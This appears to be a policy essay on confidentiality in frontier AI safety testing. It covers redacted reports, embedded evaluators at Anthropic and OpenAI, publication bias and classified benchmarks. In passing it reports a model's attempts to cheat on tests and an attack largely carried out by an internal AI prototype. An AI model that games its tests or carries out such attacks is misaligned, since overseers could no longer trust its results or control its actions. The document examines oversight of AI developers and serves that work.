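The most familiar argument for confidentiality is the risk of misuse. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors. For example, a tester's transcript might show a model correcting a beginner's mistake in growing a pathogen. If the transcript were published, anyone could read the correction without using the model.

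A critic can accept this and still ask for the rest of the record, such as the number of attempts and the success rate, because the danger lies mainly in the transcript. A success rate can help an attacker choose between models, but an attacker can also compare models on sale by trying them. How long the danger lasts also varies. A software flaw is usually harmless once the company has repaired it, while instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous.

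Testers also keep their questions private so that models aren't trained on them. This is a good reason to withhold the questions and the answer key, but not the score, the skill the test measures or how long testers had access to the model. An agency could publish questions it no longer uses so that readers could judge how hard they were.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's decision to remove much of the evidence from a METR report on how fast its models were improving. He argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and added the safety argument that publishing them could give other developers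 "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This argument is harder to answer because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The amount of computing power used in a training run, for example, would interest both competitors and anyone trying to estimate how capable the next model will be. But Anthropic would benefit from the secrecy even if McCandlish were wrong about safety, and Anthropic chose what to remove. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold the results of attacks on a released product, since competitors can attack it themselves.

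The last argument for confidentiality is that companies share more when they trust the recipient to keep the information private. In a comment to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) proposed a confidential registry in which developers would describe large training runs to their national government before starting them. The entries would include the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and the safety plans. Companies would probably put less in the registry if competitors could read it.

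UK AISI's experience suggests that an institute can publish some findings without losing access to models. In July 2026 it reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. One case can't show how much criticism a company will tolerate, and a company may be more protective of documents than of models. The argument that publishing puts access at risk is also much weaker for the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and fine a company that refuses access to a model.

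### The case against it

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the classified process under Executive Order 14409 with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

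Competent testers make mistakes too. The joint report on o1 gave two different scores for the same set of cyber tasks, which readers could notice because both were published. If the report had been classified, only people with clearance could have noticed. Supporters of secrecy can reply that outside reviewers with clearance would catch such errors without giving attackers useful information. That is a fair argument for keeping the test questions and the most sensitive results secret, but not the procedures.

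A tester that depends on voluntary access may also avoid offending the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between AI companies and their outside evaluators, with potential conflicts of interest. UK AISI and CAISI have a similar problem, because developers can stop giving them models. A tester might therefore choose milder wording, or not ask for a version of a model that the company would rather not share.

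On the other hand, testers can be blunter in private. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in 2025, and might have written them more cautiously if they were to be published. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Neither effect justifies hiding the terms of the relationship, such as who pays for the test, who approves the report and which requests the company refused.

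The table applies these arguments to the six kinds of information that developers and governments may withhold.

| Kind of information | Best reason to withhold it | What could still be public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Transcripts may contain dangerous instructions | Scores and a plain conclusion |
| Methods and test items | Models could train on the questions | The skill tested; retired questions |
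| Access to the model | An unreleased model may be a trade secret | Dates, versions and refused requests, once the model is out |
| Internal safety documents | Details of filters help attackers | A summary that marks each removal |
| Reasons for release | They may reveal weak points in the safeguards | The main argument and what would disprove it |
| Incidents | Attackers may still be able to use the flaw | An early notice, with details after the repair |

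### How to read an agency's silence

If an agency publishes nothing about a model, readers may assume it found nothing wrong. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the agency decides what to publish.

Suppose an agency tests 100 models, and outsiders know which ones. The results are worrying for 20 models and reassuring for 80. The agency publishes 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the worrying ones, perhaps because it considers the rest of those too dangerous to release.

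| Result | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Worrying | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 22 unpublished results, 14 are worrying, so an unpublished result has about a 64% chance of being worrying, compared with 20% for all the models. Only 6 of the 78 published results (about 8%) are worrying, so the published results alone understate how common worrying results are. If the decision to publish did not depend on the result, the figure for unpublished results would also be 20%.

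Suppose the agency publishes a tenth as much with the same bias, releasing 9% of reassuring results and 3% of worrying ones. An unpublished result then has about a 21% chance of being worrying, because nearly everything is unpublished. The published results are as misleading as before, since about 8% of them are worrying. CAISI's silence about most American models may resemble this case. It published so little about them that its silence on any one model is weak evidence either way.

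An agency can avoid the bias by withholding every result in a field. UK AISI may have done this in 2024, when it used identical wording to withhold its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If so, its silence revealed nothing about either model, but readers couldn't tell because it did not state such a rule. If an agency stated the rule and listed the models it had tested, readers could interpret its silence without learning any result.

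### Reviewers who read the full text

One compromise is to show the full text to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgment of it. METR, which had already reviewed redacted reports for Anthropic, published two more assessments in November 2026. These are the best evidence so far of how much such a reviewer can add.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

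METR had read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

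The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.3. Someone who read both versions carefully would have placed Anthropic much closer to a factor of two than someone who read only the public one. This is evidence that a confidential document can change a judgment of risk. However, the recipient was a private nonprofit, and the case doesn't show that any government read the same text.

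For METR's other, broader assessment, its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. They had access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could lie between 1.3 and 3.

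METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the redactions required the public to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

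Trust was a particular problem here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. If evidence clearly supports one conclusion, a trusted reader can pass that conclusion on and little is lost. But when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence, redaction also prevents other experts from proposing a better interpretation.

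### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, and can examine models during training as well as finished ones. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Someone who receives only the finished model can't examine those procedures. Government testers who get models shortly before release have the same limitation.

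Anthropic began an arrangement with METR in October. Reuters reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

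Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. UK AISI has published no biology results on a named frontier model, so readers already have few independent findings in this field, and SecureBio's level of access gives them the weakest guarantee of seeing more.

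Another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has commercial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

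OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have published more of their terms.

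| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Not given |
| Length | Not given | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and transcripts |
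| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions; restrictions on what employees say | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to explain those limits | Yes, without revealing withheld information | Yes | Yes |

The restriction on Apollo Research publishing what employees say could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the evaluators established it some other way. If OpenAI declined, the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* would let Apollo Research report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

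Transluce faces a more serious restriction, because it will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. An internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so under these terms Transluce could study a similar system without the public getting the results. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not mention giving the findings to any government.

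Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards explains some caution in a first trial, but Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier.

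Even with better access, evaluators may not understand what they see. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One researcher said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this criticism comes from the researchers.

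### Standard reports on access

Evaluators can also disclose the conditions they worked under, even when they must withhold findings. Transluce plans to use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, for this. Transluce will also report which additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency", and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

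This is probably the least risky of the compromises. The dates of a test, the model version and a list of refused requests would be of almost no use to an attacker. They would help readers judge the results, particularly when a tester reports finding no problem. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI describes UK AISI's access only as "limited", so readers can't tell whether the institute had access for hours or weeks.

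UK AISI and CAISI could publish the same details for their own tests. If a model's existence was secret, they might have to wait until its release, but the details would be just as useful for judging the test. A government may have better reason to conceal which agency's experts took part.

### Tests that protect both sides' secrets

Sometimes the company doesn't want to hand over its model and the government doesn't want to reveal its test questions. On 27 March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two will study ways to run rigorous tests when the data, model or questions must stay confidential.

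CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, software that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In outline, a researcher sends a program to the organisation that holds the data, the program runs there, and only the approved output comes back. A similar system might one day run a government's secret questions on a company's unreleased model and give both sides only the score.

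That would weaken two of the arguments for confidentiality, since a test would no longer require the company to hand over its model or the government to reveal its questions. It might also address UK AISI's concern that developers can log its tests. But someone would still have to decide whether to publish the score. Hidden questions also make errors harder to find, because the company cannot check whether the expected answers are wrong. NIST announced the work as research, without results, so its practical value is uncertain.

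### Independent assessors for classified benchmarks

Some tests will stay classified. For these, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an outside check on the process under Executive Order 14409. In the paper's interpretation of the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch an error in either step.

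The article proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for a government sponsor. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

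The proposal addresses dependence on developers better than dependence on the government. The NSA belongs to the same department that would appoint the assessors, and a center might hesitate to criticise its sponsor. Cleared assessors could still find a faulty question or a badly chosen threshold, which outsiders cannot do now. But the extra step would take time, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

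The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing those trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A power company currently has no public standard for judging whether it could qualify for early access. Publishing the criteria would not reveal how well any model can hack, so the reasons for classifying the benchmarks do not apply.
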